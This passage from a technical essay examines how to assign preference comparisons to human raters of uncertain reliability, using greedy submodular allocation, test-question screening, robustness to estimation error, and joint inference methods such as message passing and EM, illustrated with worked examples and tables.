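The single averages are perfectly accurate as averages, but they put the raters in the wrong order for both subjects. As a result, greedy allocation loses nearly all of its gain over allocating with no information. Tarable and colleagues did not test this kind of error.

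### Estimates from test questions

The longer paper adds a fourth scenario, in which the collector has to estimate the raters' error probabilities. There are 90 raters, with true error probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and 100 comparisons of equal difficulty. Each rater first answers some test questions, and the collector uses the share of wrong answers as the estimate. The collector then sorts the raters by estimate into six classes of equal width and runs the greedy algorithm, using the midpoint of each class as the error probability of its raters.

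Tarable and colleagues first checked whether sorting people into so few classes hurts the results. With perfect estimates, going from six classes to nine made only a small difference. They then varied the length of the test. With no questions, people are assigned to classes at random, so greedy has no information about their reliability. Even short tests clearly improved the results, and each further question helped less than the one before. At moderate budgets, the results with 100 questions were hard to distinguish from those with perfect estimates.

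A simplified version shows why a short test works so well. Suppose the collector wants three ratings per comparison, which takes 15 of the 90 raters. The collector picks the 15 with the best test scores, breaking ties at random, and labels each comparison by simple majority.

| Test questions per rater | Average true error of those chosen | Label error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 13.6% | 5.0% |
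| 10 | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Unlimited | 4.2% | 0.5% |

Ten questions give a poor estimate of any one rater's reliability. A rater who is wrong 25% of the time could easily miss anywhere from one to four. But very few such raters get all ten right, and the collector needs only a small group of top scorers. Most mistakes therefore involve hiring a good rater instead of a slightly better one.

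The method does well in these figures partly because the simulated raters vary so widely in quality. If their error probabilities lay between 0.2 and 0.3 instead, choosing the best sixth with perfect knowledge would cut the label error only from 15.6% to 11.2%, and a ten-question test could hardly tell the raters apart. A vendor that screens its raters before they start will probably supply a pool with a narrower range. The benefit also depends on the budget, since at 18 ratings per comparison all 90 raters are working at full capacity and the collector has no spare raters to choose from.

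Testing also costs money. Giving 100 questions to each of 90 raters means collecting 9,000 answers, when the pool can supply at most 1,800 ratings for the job itself. Estimates based on that many answers make sense only if they come free from earlier work, as Tarable and colleagues suggest they could, or if the same raters will stay for many projects. A ten-question test is easier to justify. It takes 900 answers, which brings the total to 1,200 with the 300 ratings. If a test answer costs the same as a rating and the known answers cost nothing, the same money would buy 12 ratings per comparison from randomly chosen raters, with a label error of about 3.4%, compared with 2.0% when the test is used.

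For preference data, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends a similar number of test questions, from a few tens to a hundred. It also recommends that the questions resemble the rest of the data and have clear answers, since a comparison that splits careful people evenly can't separate a careful rater from a careless one. These two requirements can conflict when many of the real comparisons are close calls. A test made only of clear comparisons will then be easier than the real work, and raters will look more reliable than they are.

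In Tarable and colleagues' fourth scenario, each rater is as likely to err on a test question as on a real comparison, so the estimates are noisy but right on average, and they become more accurate as the test gets longer. A longer test would not correct an estimate that is consistently too high or too low, for instance because the test covers the wrong subjects. The four scenarios are good evidence that greedy assignment still works when raters differ within a class and when tests are short. They do not include estimates that are systematically too high or too low, or that reverse the order of the raters.

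### Choosing real raters

All of this evidence is simulated, and nobody appears to have repeated the allocation experiments with real raters. The closest study is by Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, who looked at the simpler problem of whom to hire. They used three sets of answers from crowdsourcing platforms:

- 31 people answering 75 general-knowledge questions;
- 35 people deciding which of four Wikipedia pages a term in a sentence referred to, for 50 sentences;
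- 39 people telling apart two species of blue bird in 108 photographs.

In each trial, Li and Liu picked 10 items at random as test questions, scored everyone on them, chose a team, and measured how accurately that team labelled the items. They averaged the results over 100 trials.

Their method ranks raters by test score and stops hiring when another rater would add more noise than signal. With two possible answers, a rater with error probability p contributes (1 − 2p)², and a team's score is the sum of its members' contributions divided by the square root of its size. Ana, whose error probability is 0.1, scores 0.64 alone. Adding Ben, whose error probability is 0.3, raises the sum to 0.80 but lowers the score to 0.57, so the method would hire only Ana. The score is not submodular, but without capacity limits the collector can find the best team exactly by going down the ranking.

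The method never selected more than nine people in these experiments, and usually no more than six for the Wikipedia task. When the budget allowed for a large team, these small teams were more accurate than teams that used the full budget, whether Li and Liu filled the larger teams at random or from the top of the ranking. The larger teams were less accurate even though joint inference was used to combine their answers. As Li and Liu added people from further down the ranking, accuracy rose at first and then fell, probably because the weaker raters made it harder to work out who was reliable. Ten questions were therefore enough to choose a good team from real people, on tasks as different as trivia and bird identification.

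Li and Liu also found a flaw in using rough estimates directly. A spammer's true contribution is zero, but few spammers will get exactly five out of ten on the test. Those who get seven look useful, and so do those who get three, since the collector could reverse their answers. Squaring makes both kinds of luck look like skill, so the average spammer scores 0.1 after ten questions. The reliability estimates are right on average, but the objective computed from them is too high, especially for raters whose scores are least certain.

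The remedy is to subtract an estimate of this excess from each rater's contribution. In a simulation with 31 raters and ten test questions, the uncorrected version hired slightly more people and was slightly less accurate than the corrected one. The difference shrank as the tests got longer. Poor estimates do make the results worse, but only slightly for a collector who just has to pick a team.

Weighting the answers was more sensitive to poor estimates, as Tarable and colleagues had also found. On some of the real data, the log-odds vote did worse than a vote with weights proportional to 1 − 2p, again because the logarithm gives enormous weight to a perfect score on a short test. Capping those weights did not entirely fix the problem, though heavier capping and longer tests both helped.

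Li and Liu's raters all had time to judge every item, so their study leaves out the capacity limits that make allocation difficult. Their questions also had answers that someone could look up, which preference data often lacks.

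## The view that errors in the objective void the guarantee

The evidence in favour of rough estimates comes from particular pools of raters, and another pool might behave differently. The greedy algorithm's guarantee holds for every pool, but only for the objective that the algorithm computes. Theorists have shown that when greedy maximises a slightly wrong version of a submodular function, errors of around 1% can, in the worst case, leave it with a small fraction of the best value.

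### Errors that vary from set to set

Horel and Singer (2016), in *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions*, assume a true objective f that is monotone and submodular. The algorithm sees only a distorted version F, where

(1 − ε) f(S) ≤ F(S) ≤ (1 + ε) f(S)

for every set S. Within that band the error can take any value, and an adversary may choose it separately for each set. The algorithm can look up F for any set, one at a time, and has to find a good set in a reasonable number of lookups.

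With unlimited lookups, a collector could check every permitted allocation and choose the one with the highest F. That allocation would achieve at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) of the best true value, which is 98% when ε is 1%. The difficulty is finding that allocation quickly. Horel and Singer prove that once ε is above roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of elements to choose from, no algorithm with polynomially many lookups can guarantee any fixed share of the best value. For 100 comparisons and 300 raters, n is 30,000 pairs and 1/√n is about 0.6%.

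The proof hides a good allocation, a randomly chosen set H of pairs, among many ordinary ones. Under the true objective, every pair in H adds 1, while pairs outside H add 1 each only until their total reaches a low cap. A decoy objective depends only on how many pairs a set contains. If the budget is the size of H, then H is the best allocation, and its true value is far higher than the decoy value of any allocation of that size. But an algorithm without access to H looks up sets that contain about the average share of it, and on those sets the two objectives differ by less than ε. The adversary can therefore answer every lookup from the decoy, and the answers reveal nothing about H. The construction needs only a budget, so the result also covers budgets combined with rater capacities.

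This result is about very large problems. For any β between 0 and 1/2, an error of n^(β − 1/2) limits the ratio to 2/n^(β/2) for every algorithm that makes fewer than about 2^(n^(β/2)) lookups, up to an unspecified constant in the exponent. With 30,000 pairs and β = 1/4, the error is 7.6%, the limit on the ratio is 55%, and the threshold is about a dozen lookups, while greedy makes millions. The theorem shows that no method can work for every n, but it doesn't rule out a good method for a dataset of this size.

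### Why the number of ratings matters

Greedy itself has a simpler weakness. Horel and Singer show that it keeps a constant ratio under a matroid only if ε is at most of order 1/k, where k is the matroid's rank. For a collector, k is the number of ratings in a full allocation. If G is the greedy allocation and O the best one, their proof gives

f(G) ≥ f(O) / (2(1 + kε/(1 − ε))).

(The published bound has an additional factor of (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which comes from converting f back into F.) The bound is the usual one half when there is no error, but when ε > 0 it falls quickly as k grows.

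| Error ε | Guarantee with 300 ratings | Guarantee with 3,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 49% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 38% | 12% |
| 1% | 12% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.15% |

The factor k enters through the step of the proof that compares each greedy choice g with a pair o from the best allocation that was available at the same moment. Without errors, g adds at least as much as o. With errors, the algorithm knows only that F is at least as high after adding g as after adding o. Translating this back into f gives

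gain from o ≤ gain from g + (2ε/(1 − ε)) × f(the allocation after adding g).

The last term is a fraction of the total value collected so far, however small the gain from g was. The proof adds k such inequalities, so the possible loss is k times that fraction.

Suppose each of 100 comparisons has three raters who are each wrong 20% of the time. Their ratings give 59 bits of information in total, and the third rating of a comparison adds 0.13 bits. A 1% error in the total is 0.59 bits, more than four times that gain, so it can make a useless rating look better than a useful one.

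Errors in the gains do much less harm. Schwartzman (2024), in *Mini-batch Submodular Maximization*, describes a result that began with Goundan and Schulz in 2007. If every pair that greedy picks has a true gain of at least 1 − ε times the largest available, greedy is guaranteed (1 − ε)/2 of the best value under a matroid. For an ε of 10%, that is 45%, whether the collector buys 300 ratings or 3,000. Schwartzman also considers gains that are off by a fraction of the best total value, and there the tolerable fraction again shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

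### A nearly additive function that defeats greedy

Horel and Singer show that greedy cannot tolerate errors much larger than 1/k, even when the true objective is a plain sum. Without errors, greedy would maximise a sum exactly under a budget. Take an ε of 1%, a budget of 1,000 pairs, and these 2,000 pairs to choose from:

- 50 top pairs, worth 2 each;
- 975 middling pairs, worth 1 each;
- 975 nearly worthless pairs, worth 0.0005 each.

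The best choice is all 50 top pairs and 950 middling ones, for a total of 1,050.

The adversary now subtracts 1 from the value of any set that contains all the top pairs, exactly one middling pair, and any number of nearly worthless ones. Such a set is worth at least 101, so the change is within 1%. Greedy starts with the top pairs and reaches 100. A middling pair then appears to add nothing, while a nearly worthless one adds 0.0005, so greedy takes the nearly worthless one. It faces the same choice at every later step and finishes with about 100.5, less than a tenth of the best value. Adding two middling pairs at once would have raised the value by the full 2, but greedy considers only one pair at a time.

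(The published proof lowers the value only when no worthless pair is present. Greedy would then recover after taking one of them. Lowering it for any number of worthless pairs, as here, repairs the argument.)

The distorted function has increasing returns, as label error did, because the first middling pair adds nothing and the second adds 2.

### Random noise

Assuming that an adversary picks the worst error for every set is pessimistic. *Submodular Optimization under Noise* (Hassidim and Singer, 2016) instead assumes that the errors are random. Each set's value is multiplied by a random number, which is drawn independently for each set and stays the same when that set is looked up again. If every lookup had fresh noise, the collector could average repeated lookups and the problem would mostly disappear.

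Plain greedy can still fail. Suppose there are a million pairs, of which 1,000 good ones are worth about 32 each and the rest are worth 1. The budget is 1,000 pairs, and each estimate of the total value has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1%. Greedy picks good pairs at first. After 60 of them the total is about 1,900, so one standard deviation of noise is 19. The largest upward error is about 3.2 standard deviations among the 940 remaining good pairs and about 4.9 among the 999,000 poor ones. The difference is about 31, which cancels the advantage of a good pair, so greedy takes mostly poor pairs from then on. By a rough calculation, it ends with less than a fifth of the best possible value.

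Hassidim and Singer say the same kind of example works for uniform noise, but that seems wrong. Uniform noise has a maximum, and the largest noise value among several hundred good candidates is so close to it that the poor candidates gain almost nothing from being more numerous. The harm from random noise therefore depends on how often it produces extreme values.

Hassidim and Singer recover a ratio close to 1 − 1/e for a budget of more than two elements by smoothing, which means averaging over similar sets. Capacities make this harder because smoothing adds pairs to the allocation, which may then exceed the limits. In *Efficient Submodular Optimization under Noise*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that an earlier claim to have solved the problem for matroids was invalid, and give a solution based on local search, the pair-swapping method of Filmus and Ward. They reason that local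 search needs only the values of whole allocations, while greedy must find the largest gain, and noise distorts gains more than values. Their guarantee under a matroid is (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 32%, which is lower than the 50% that greedy guarantees without noise.

Bhawalkar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Approach to Submodular Maximization Under Noise*, raise this ratio to 1 − 1/e, the best possible even without noise. Their method has four steps.

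1. Choose any complete allocation and draw a small random set H of h pairs from it.
2. To value a candidate set S, draw many different subsets of H with t pairs each, add each subset to S, look up the noisy values of the enlarged sets, and average them.
3. Run a standard algorithm, such as continuous greedy, on these averages, considering only sets that would still respect the limits if all of H were added.
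4. Add t random pairs from H to the result.

Each lookup in step 2 uses a different set, so the errors are independent and mostly cancel. With h = 20 and t = 4 there are 4,845 possible subsets, and averaging 200 of them cuts the noise by a factor of about 14. The average estimates the value of S plus a few random extra pairs. This smoothed objective is still submodular, and step 4 turns the solution into an allocation with the same expected value. Reserving space for H loses about h/(r − h) of the best value, where r is the rank, so H has to be small compared with the whole allocation.

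The proof needs a much larger H than that. For 30,000 pairs, moderate noise and a tolerance of 0.1, Bhawalkar and colleagues' formulas require an H of about 7,200 pairs and more than 10²⁴ lookups for each value. A pool of 300 raters with time for 20 comparisons each can supply only 6,000 ratings, so H would not fit. Much smaller settings helped in their simulations, which had no capacity limits and used an objective that could fall as the set grew. With 50 elements, an algorithm that used the noisy values directly reached 60% of the best value, and a random subset reached 55%. Smoothing with the 200-lookup settings raised the algorithm's result to 74%, and using exact values gave 94%.

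### Planning for the worst plausible reliabilities

A collector who distrusts the estimates can also plan for several possibilities at once. In *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*, Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008) take a list of plausible objectives and look for the set that maximizes the lowest value across the list. For preference data, each objective could be the information computed from one plausible table of reliabilities.

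The conference version, *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, shows that running greedy on the lowest value can go badly wrong. Its example can be adapted to raters. Suppose one of Fay and Gus is perfect and the other guesses, but a vendor may have mixed up their records, so nobody knows which is which. Two other raters are known to be wrong 45% of the time. The collector wants two ratings of one comparison. Hiring both Fay and Gus guarantees one bit, but either of them alone might contribute nothing, so greedy picks the two weak raters, who together supply 0.014 bits.

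Krause and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any share of the best worst-case value, however small, within the original budget. They therefore allow a larger budget. Their algorithm, Saturate, sets a target value and caps every objective at that target, so that doing very well under one table can't make up for doing badly under another. It then averages the capped objectives, which gives a submodular function, and adds elements greedily until the average reaches the target, which happens only when every objective has reached it. If this takes too many elements, Saturate lowers the target; otherwise it raises it. With Fay and Gus and a target of one bit, hiring either raises the average by half a bit, so greedy takes both.

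The result is at least as good in the worst case as the best set within the original budget. For objectives that take whole-number values, the budget has to grow by a factor of up to

1 + ln(the largest total that one element adds, summed over all the objectives).

Suppose the collector has ten plausible tables, counts information in tenths of a bit, and finds that the best single rating is worth five tenths in every table. These values sum to 50 tenths across the tables, which makes the factor 4.9, so a budget of 300 ratings becomes about 1,470. Krause and colleagues show that a substantially smaller factor is unlikely to be possible in general. The extra budget may be unnecessary in practice. When they ran Saturate without it to choose rainfall measurement sites from 167 locations, Saturate performed nearly as well as a carefully tuned search method, and better when choosing 30 or more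 sites.

Their guarantee is for a budget, though, and raters' capacities are harder to increase. A rater with time for 20 comparisons can't do 98.

The collector needs much less computation if each rater's error probability has its own range and every combination of values within those ranges is considered possible. The worst case for every allocation then puts each rater at the unreliable end of their range, because information never increases when a rater gets worse. The collector can compute the ordinary information objective from these worst-case error probabilities and run greedy once. This guarantees at least half the best worst-case value, within the original budget and capacities. It also favours raters with long records, since someone who got 10 of 100 test questions wrong has a narrower range than someone who got 1 of 10 wrong. Saturate is needed only when the possibilities are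 linked, as with Fay and Gus, where one of the two must be good.

### Wrong reliabilities keep the objective submodular

The main reply to this view is that wrong reliabilities produce a more restricted kind of error than these theorems allow. The adversary can choose a separate error for each of the 2^30,000 sets of pairs, while a collector with 300 raters can get at most 300 reliabilities wrong, or 30,000 if reliability differs by comparison. The plug-in objective computed from those reliabilities is the correct information objective for some other pool of raters. It therefore has diminishing returns and can't reproduce the example above where greedy fails, in which one middling pair adds nothing and a second adds 2.

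Greedy therefore still reaches half the best value of the plug-in objective. If that objective is within 10% of the true one for every allocation, greedy also reaches at least 41% of the best true value, regardless of the number of ratings. The general bound for the same error and 300 ratings was 1.5%. Horel and Singer accept this in their introduction, writing that if the approximate function is still submodular, "modest errors translate to modest loss in quality of approximation", and that "all bets" are off only when it stops being submodular.

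The errors also cancel in a way that is missing from the general model. Under the information objective, the gain from a rating depends only on the raters who judge that comparison. A mistake about the raters on the other 99 comparisons changes the total by the same amount before and after the rating is added, so it does not affect the gain. The collector's errors are therefore closer to Goundan and Schulz's errors in gains, whose harm did not grow with the number of ratings.

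The impossibility results therefore don't apply directly to a collector with poor estimates, and neither do the repairs for random noise. Smoothing works because different sets have independent errors. If the collector underestimates one excellent rater, every allocation that uses this rater looks worse than it is, so averaging over similar allocations doesn't remove the error. Hassidim and Singer give an extreme example in which one element is worth far more than all the others, but the error makes every set containing it look ordinary. No algorithm can do better than picking an element at random, because the special element can't be identified from the values. The collector would need new evidence about the rater to correct the estimate.

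The plug-in objective can also be submodular and still have large errors. When the collector rated specialists by their average over code and medicine, the objective was submodular and greedy maximised it as usual, but greedy lost nearly all of its advantage over random assignment.

The general theorems do matter when a collector measures the objective instead of calculating it. For example, a collector might train a small reward model on the ratings from each candidate allocation and use its accuracy as the allocation's value. Each training run would then have its own error, and the measured values might not be submodular. Horel and Singer estimate how many samples greedy would have to average. If the possible values lie in a fixed range, on the order of n² log n samples per set are enough for a constant approximation ratio, while n log n samples can leave errors too large for any algorithm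 to guarantee one. For 30,000 pairs, n² log n is about nine billion. The information objective needs no sampling, because three raters can give only eight patterns of answers to a comparison and a computer can sum over them exactly.

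## The view that reliability should be inferred after random assignment

A collector who distrusts the reliability estimates can assign comparisons to raters at random and infer reliability from their answers. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Iterative Learning for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, proved that this approach needs only a constant factor more ratings than the best method that fixes all assignments in advance. A longer paper, *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2013), extended the result to methods that choose each assignment after seeing the earlier answers.

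### Dealing out the comparisons

Karger and colleagues considered open platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where a rater picks up a batch of comparisons, answers them, collects the fee and leaves. The collector cannot choose who takes the next batch and may never see the same person again, so the collector decides only which comparisons go into each batch and how to combine the answers.

The collector first fixes the number of ratings per comparison, ℓ, and the number of comparisons per rater, r. With 1,000 comparisons, ℓ = 6 and r = 20, the job needs 300 raters. Random assignment is like writing each comparison on six slips of paper and each rater's name on 20, then shuffling both piles and pairing them off. Drawing a line for every pair gives a random regular graph, in which each comparison has six lines and each rater has 20. On average, (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)/2 pairs come up twice, or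 about 48 of the 6,000 here. That number stays the same however large the dataset gets.

A large graph of this kind has very few short loops, so two raters who share one comparison rarely share another. This makes a rater's record on other comparisons almost independent of the answers to this one, and the proof depends on that near-independence.

### Passing messages

Write an answer of "A" as +1 and "B" as −1, and let a_tw be rater w's answer to comparison t. The method attaches two numbers, called messages, to every line of the graph. The message x from comparison t to rater w measures how strongly the other raters' answers favour A. The message y from rater w to comparison t measures how well w's answers to other comparisons fit the current labels. Each round updates them as follows:

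- x(t→w) = the sum of a_tv × y(v→t) over the other raters v of comparison t;
- y(w→t) = the sum of a_sw × x(s→w) over the other comparisons s that w judged.

The y messages start as random numbers with an average of 1. After some rounds, the collector adds up a_tw × y(w→t) over the raters of comparison t and chooses A if the total is positive. If every y started at exactly 1, stopping after one round would give the majority vote. Further rounds turn it into a weighted vote whose weights come entirely from the answers.

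### A table small enough to work by hand

Giving each rater and each comparison a single score makes the arithmetic easier and leaves nothing out of the sums. Suppose A is the better response in all four comparisons below. Hal and Ida are always right, while Jan, Kim and Leo guess and each get two right.

| Comparison | Hal | Ida | Jan | Kim | Leo | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
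| 1 | + | + | − | − | − | −1 | 4 | 80 |
| 2 | + | + | + | − | + | 3 | 20 | 144 |
| 3 | + | + | − | + | + | 3 | 20 | 144 |
| 4 | + | + | + | + | − | 3 | 20 | 144 |

Round 1 is a majority vote, and it gets comparison 1 wrong. A rater's score is the sum of their answers, each multiplied by the comparison's score. Hal and Ida get −1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 8, while Jan gets 1 + 3 − 3 + 3 = 4, as do Kim and Leo. In round 2, comparison 1 scores 8 + 8 − 4 − 4 − 4 = 4, so its label is now right. The raters' next scores are 64 for Hal and Ida and 16 for the others. With more rounds, the guessers' scores approach zero relative to Hal's and Ida's, and the four comparisons' scores become equal.

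This procedure, called power iteration, finds the leading singular vectors of the table, which are the list of comparison scores and the list of rater scores whose products best reproduce the answers. Here they are proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

This works because a rater with error probability p gives an average answer of (1 − 2p) times the correct label, so each entry in the table of average answers is the product of one number for the comparison and one for the rater. The actual answers are these products plus noise, and the leading singular vector recovers the labels when the products are large enough relative to the noise.

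Karger and colleagues' messages differ from power iteration only in that each message leaves out the answer on its own line, so no answer counts as evidence for its own reliability. This change allowed them to prove a much stronger bound on the error, but it suits large, sparse graphs. On the small table above, with every y starting at 1, in round 2 their rule gets comparison 1 right and the other three wrong.

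### How many ratings it takes

The result depends on the pool of raters through one number, its collective quality

q = E[(1 − 2p)²],

which is the average over the pool of the (1 − 2p)² that Li and Liu used to score raters. It is 1 if every rater is perfect and 0 if all are spammers. For the pool that Tarable and colleagues simulated, in which half the raters guess, q is 0.208.

The method needs on the order of (1/q) log(1/ε) ratings per comparison to bring the label error down to ε, while majority voting can need on the order of (1/q²) log(1/ε). Suppose a tenth of the pool is perfect and the rest guess, so q = 0.1. Among ℓ raters, the roughly ℓ/10 perfect ones shift the vote toward the correct label, while the guessers shift it at random by around √ℓ. The majority is therefore reliably correct only when ℓ is well above 100. Someone who could recognise the perfect raters would need only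 one of them per comparison, which takes about ten ratings.

The same kind of pool gives the lower bound. When all ℓ raters of a comparison are spammers, even a collector who knows every rater's reliability must guess. The resulting error is (1 − q)^ℓ/2, so ℓ must grow like (1/q) log(1/ε) whatever the inference method.

Choosing comparisons adaptively doesn't change this order in the worst case. Suppose the useful raters are right 90% of the time and everyone else guesses. The chance that a useful rater takes the next comparison is the same whichever comparison the collector offers, so getting each useful answer takes the same number of ratings on average. Because useful raters also make mistakes, reducing the error to ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) of their answers.

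Test questions don't change how the number of ratings required scales either, if the collector uses them only to weight answers, because the lower bound already assumes perfect knowledge of the raters. They help more when used to screen raters. Excluding all the spammers from Tarable and colleagues' pool would double q to 0.416, roughly halving the number of ratings required. When several pools have different prices, Karger and colleagues recommend the one with the highest q per dollar. By that rule, raters who are wrong 10% of the time are worth up to four times the price of raters who are wrong 30% of the time.

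### What the proof assumes

To choose ℓ, the collector needs a rough value of q but not the distribution of reliability in the pool. Karger and colleagues suggest guessing q = 1/2, collecting two separate sets of ratings, and comparing the labels they produce. If the labels disagree too often, the collector halves the guess and tries again, which multiplies the total number of ratings only by a constant.

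The other assumptions are stronger. Raters must err independently and be equally reliable on every comparison, and all comparisons must be equally difficult. Raters must also be right more often than wrong on average. Without this last assumption, reversing every label and treating good raters as bad ones, and bad as good, would explain the answers equally well.

Joint inference also needs enough overlap between raters. It beats majority voting only when (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² is above 1. With q = 0.208 and r = 20 comparisons per rater, this takes at least ℓ = 3 ratings per comparison. Below the threshold, extra rounds of inference make the labels worse, and Karger and colleagues observed similar behaviour in other forms of joint inference. If each comparison has only one rating, (ℓ − 1) is zero and the method cannot infer reliability, because no two raters have answered the same question.

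Their experiment with real people used a task similar in form to preference rating. On Mechanical Turk, 28 people judged which of two colours was more like a third, for 50 sets of colours, and the correct answers came from a standard measure of colour distance. The pool's q was about 0.175, so the predicted threshold was about five ratings per comparison, but the method overtook majority voting at around eight.

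### When adaptive assignment does better

The worst-case result doesn't rule out pools in which adaptive assignment is far better, and Karger and colleagues give an example. Some raters are perfect, the rest guess, and there are 10,000 comparisons in 100 groups of 100. The collector gives each group to one new rater at a time until two of them agree on all 100 answers. Two guessers would agree on all 100 with probability 2^(−100), so the matching answers are almost certainly right. If 30% of raters are perfect, this takes about seven ratings per comparison. A fixed assignment with seven ratings per comparison would have an error rate of at least 4%, because some comparisons would get only guessers.

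If no rater in the pool is perfect, the method's labels become useless as the groups grow. A rater who is wrong 5% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 comparisons without a mistake.

A more practical reason for adaptive assignment is that some comparisons are harder than others. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, give each comparison a probability, a, that a perfect rater would choose A. They measure the comparison's clarity as λ = (2a − 1)², which is 1 for an obvious comparison and 0 for an even split. The correct label is whatever most of the crowd would choose.

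Under a fixed assignment, every comparison gets the same number of ratings, which must be large enough for the least clear ones. The number needed per comparison is of order (1/(λ_min q)) log(1/ε), where λ_min is the lowest clarity in the dataset. The best adaptive method replaces λ_min with the harmonic mean of the clarities, which is never lower.

Khetan and Oh's own method works in rounds. It collects a few ratings for every comparison, runs the message-passing inference, and settles the comparisons whose totals are far enough from zero. The rest go to new raters, and each comparison gets at least twice as many ratings at the next level of difficulty. In one simulation, 1,800 comparisons had clarities of 1, 1/4 and 1/16 in equal numbers, so the harmonic mean was 1/7 and the predicted reduction in ratings was a factor of 16/7, or about 2.3. Fixed assignment took 360 ratings per comparison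 to reach an error of 0.2%, and the adaptive method took 180.

The proof behind this covers only very large datasets and assumes that an oracle supplies the average clarity of the comparisons not yet settled. The simulations showed the gain even when they estimated that average from the answers.

For preference data, the extra ratings may also go to the wrong comparisons. When a comparison has a clarity of 1/16, even perfect raters split 62.5% to 37.5%. A third of the comparisons in the simulated dataset are this unclear, and an ideal allocation would spend about three quarters of its ratings on them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, such a split corresponds to a score difference of only 0.5, so identifying the majority preference with certainty probably does little to improve the reward model.

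### What equal order hides

One method can need several times as many ratings as another even when their budgets have the same order. Karger and colleagues' bounds are too far apart for a collector to set a budget from them. For Tarable and colleagues' pool and an error of 1%, 815 ratings per comparison are enough, and a fixed assignment needs at least 9.4 in the worst case.

*Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (Gao, Lu and Zhou, 2016) gives a more precise result. With the best weighting, once there are many ratings, each further rating from someone with error probability p multiplies the label error by about 2√(p(1 − p)). This factor is 0.6 for a good rater in the pool, 0.8 for a fair one and 1 for a spammer. The average for a randomly drawn rater is 0.88, which works out at about 22 ratings for a label error of 1%.

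If the collector instead keeps adding ratings to whichever comparison is least certain, the number of ratings needed depends on how fast the log-odds of the correct label grow on average. *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, 2019) derives this rate for raters who arrive at random. When reliabilities are known, the rate is the average of (1 − 2p) log((1 − p)/p), which is 0.51 per rating in this pool. An error of 1% requires log-odds of about 4.6, which takes about nine ratings on average.

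| Assignment and voting rule | Ratings per comparison for 1% error |
|---|---|
| Random raters, simple majority | about 50 |
| Random raters, ideal weights | about 22 |
| Random raters, ideal weights, extra ratings for uncertain comparisons | about 9 |
| Good raters only, simple majority | 5 |

The ideal weights assume that the collector knows each rater's reliability when combining the answers, so actual joint inference would need somewhat more ratings. All the comparisons here are equally difficult. In that setting adaptive assignment does not change the budget's order of growth, but it still more than halves the budget. Karger and colleagues' comparison does not cover the greedy allocation in the last row, because their collector cannot choose raters. Their method is optimal among those that use whoever turns up, and in this pool it assigns most of the ratings to people who contribute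 little.

### Applying it to preference data

In a typical preference-data project, the collector probably can choose raters. A vendor that delivers data in weekly batches can reuse the same raters and record who gave which answer. Karger and colleagues accept that adaptive methods could do much better when raters are identifiable and reusable. They assumed otherwise because tracking people on open platforms was almost impossible, and a banned rater could open a new account. Their model better fits data from ordinary chatbot users, the source that *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers, since most users may judge only a few pairs. But having so few judgments per user also weakens the inference, because the required budget grows like 1/q² instead of 1/q if r stays small.

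Joint inference can be useful after any assignment with enough overlap, whether or not the raters are already known. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to preference comparisons using EM, a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. EM alternates between estimating the labels from the raters' error rates and estimating the error rates from the labels. The paper argues that this method is fair even to raters who were given more of the ambiguous comparisons. That seems too optimistic, because the model has no term for difficulty. If the estimated label is only 60% certain, a rater who chose it gets credit for 0.6 of a correct answer. Random assignment protects raters better, since everyone gets a similar mix of easy and hard comparisons.

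The collector also has to record who gave each answer and buy several ratings per comparison. Many pipelines have no use for the record of who answered, because the standard way of fitting a reward model pools all the answers and ignores who gave them, as *PEBS* (2026) points out.

Simulations suggest that the gain can be worthwhile with few ratings. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), simulated raters gave three to seven votes per item, and EM was 6 to 7 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. Its advantage was 3 to 3.5 points when no raters were deliberately hostile. Results with real people are less encouraging. Manino and colleagues compared several methods on five public datasets with known answers, including the bird photographs that Li and Liu used.

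| Dataset | Ratings per item | Majority error | EM error | Error of Karger and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 39 | 24.1% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Ducks | 40 | 30.6% | 41.2% | 39.6% |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | 10 | 10.0% | 7.2% | 49.1% |
| TEMP (which event came first) | 10 | 5.7% | 6.1% | 56.7% |
| TREC (relevance of search results) | 3 | 25.7% | 21.7% | 25.9% |

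Majority voting beat EM on three of the five datasets. On RTE and TEMP, the method with the optimality proof did no better than guessing. Manino and colleagues don't explain this, but uneven workloads are a possible cause. A rater's message is a sum over the rater's other answers, so someone who rated hundreds of items can outweigh everyone else on an item. The regular graph prevents this by giving every rater the same number of comparisons, but people on open platforms often choose how much to do.

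Errors that many raters share are a likely explanation for the bird and duck results, because joint inference gives extra weight to people who agree with each other, even when they agree on the wrong answer. Too few ratings can't be the cause, since each photograph had about 40.

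## The view that reliability should be learned during collection

The fourth view is that the collector should spend part of the budget on measuring raters early and give later comparisons to those who have done well so far. A collector who assigns comparisons at random finds out which raters were guessing only after paying them. In Tarable and colleagues' pool, random assignment needs about 22 ratings per comparison for a 1% label error even with ideal weights, and half of those ratings come from spammers.

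Preference-data projects suit this approach because the same people often work on a project for weeks, so the collector can apply lessons from the first batch to every later one. Early answers also show which comparisons are hard, and Khetan and Oh's savings came from knowing this.

### What test questions buy

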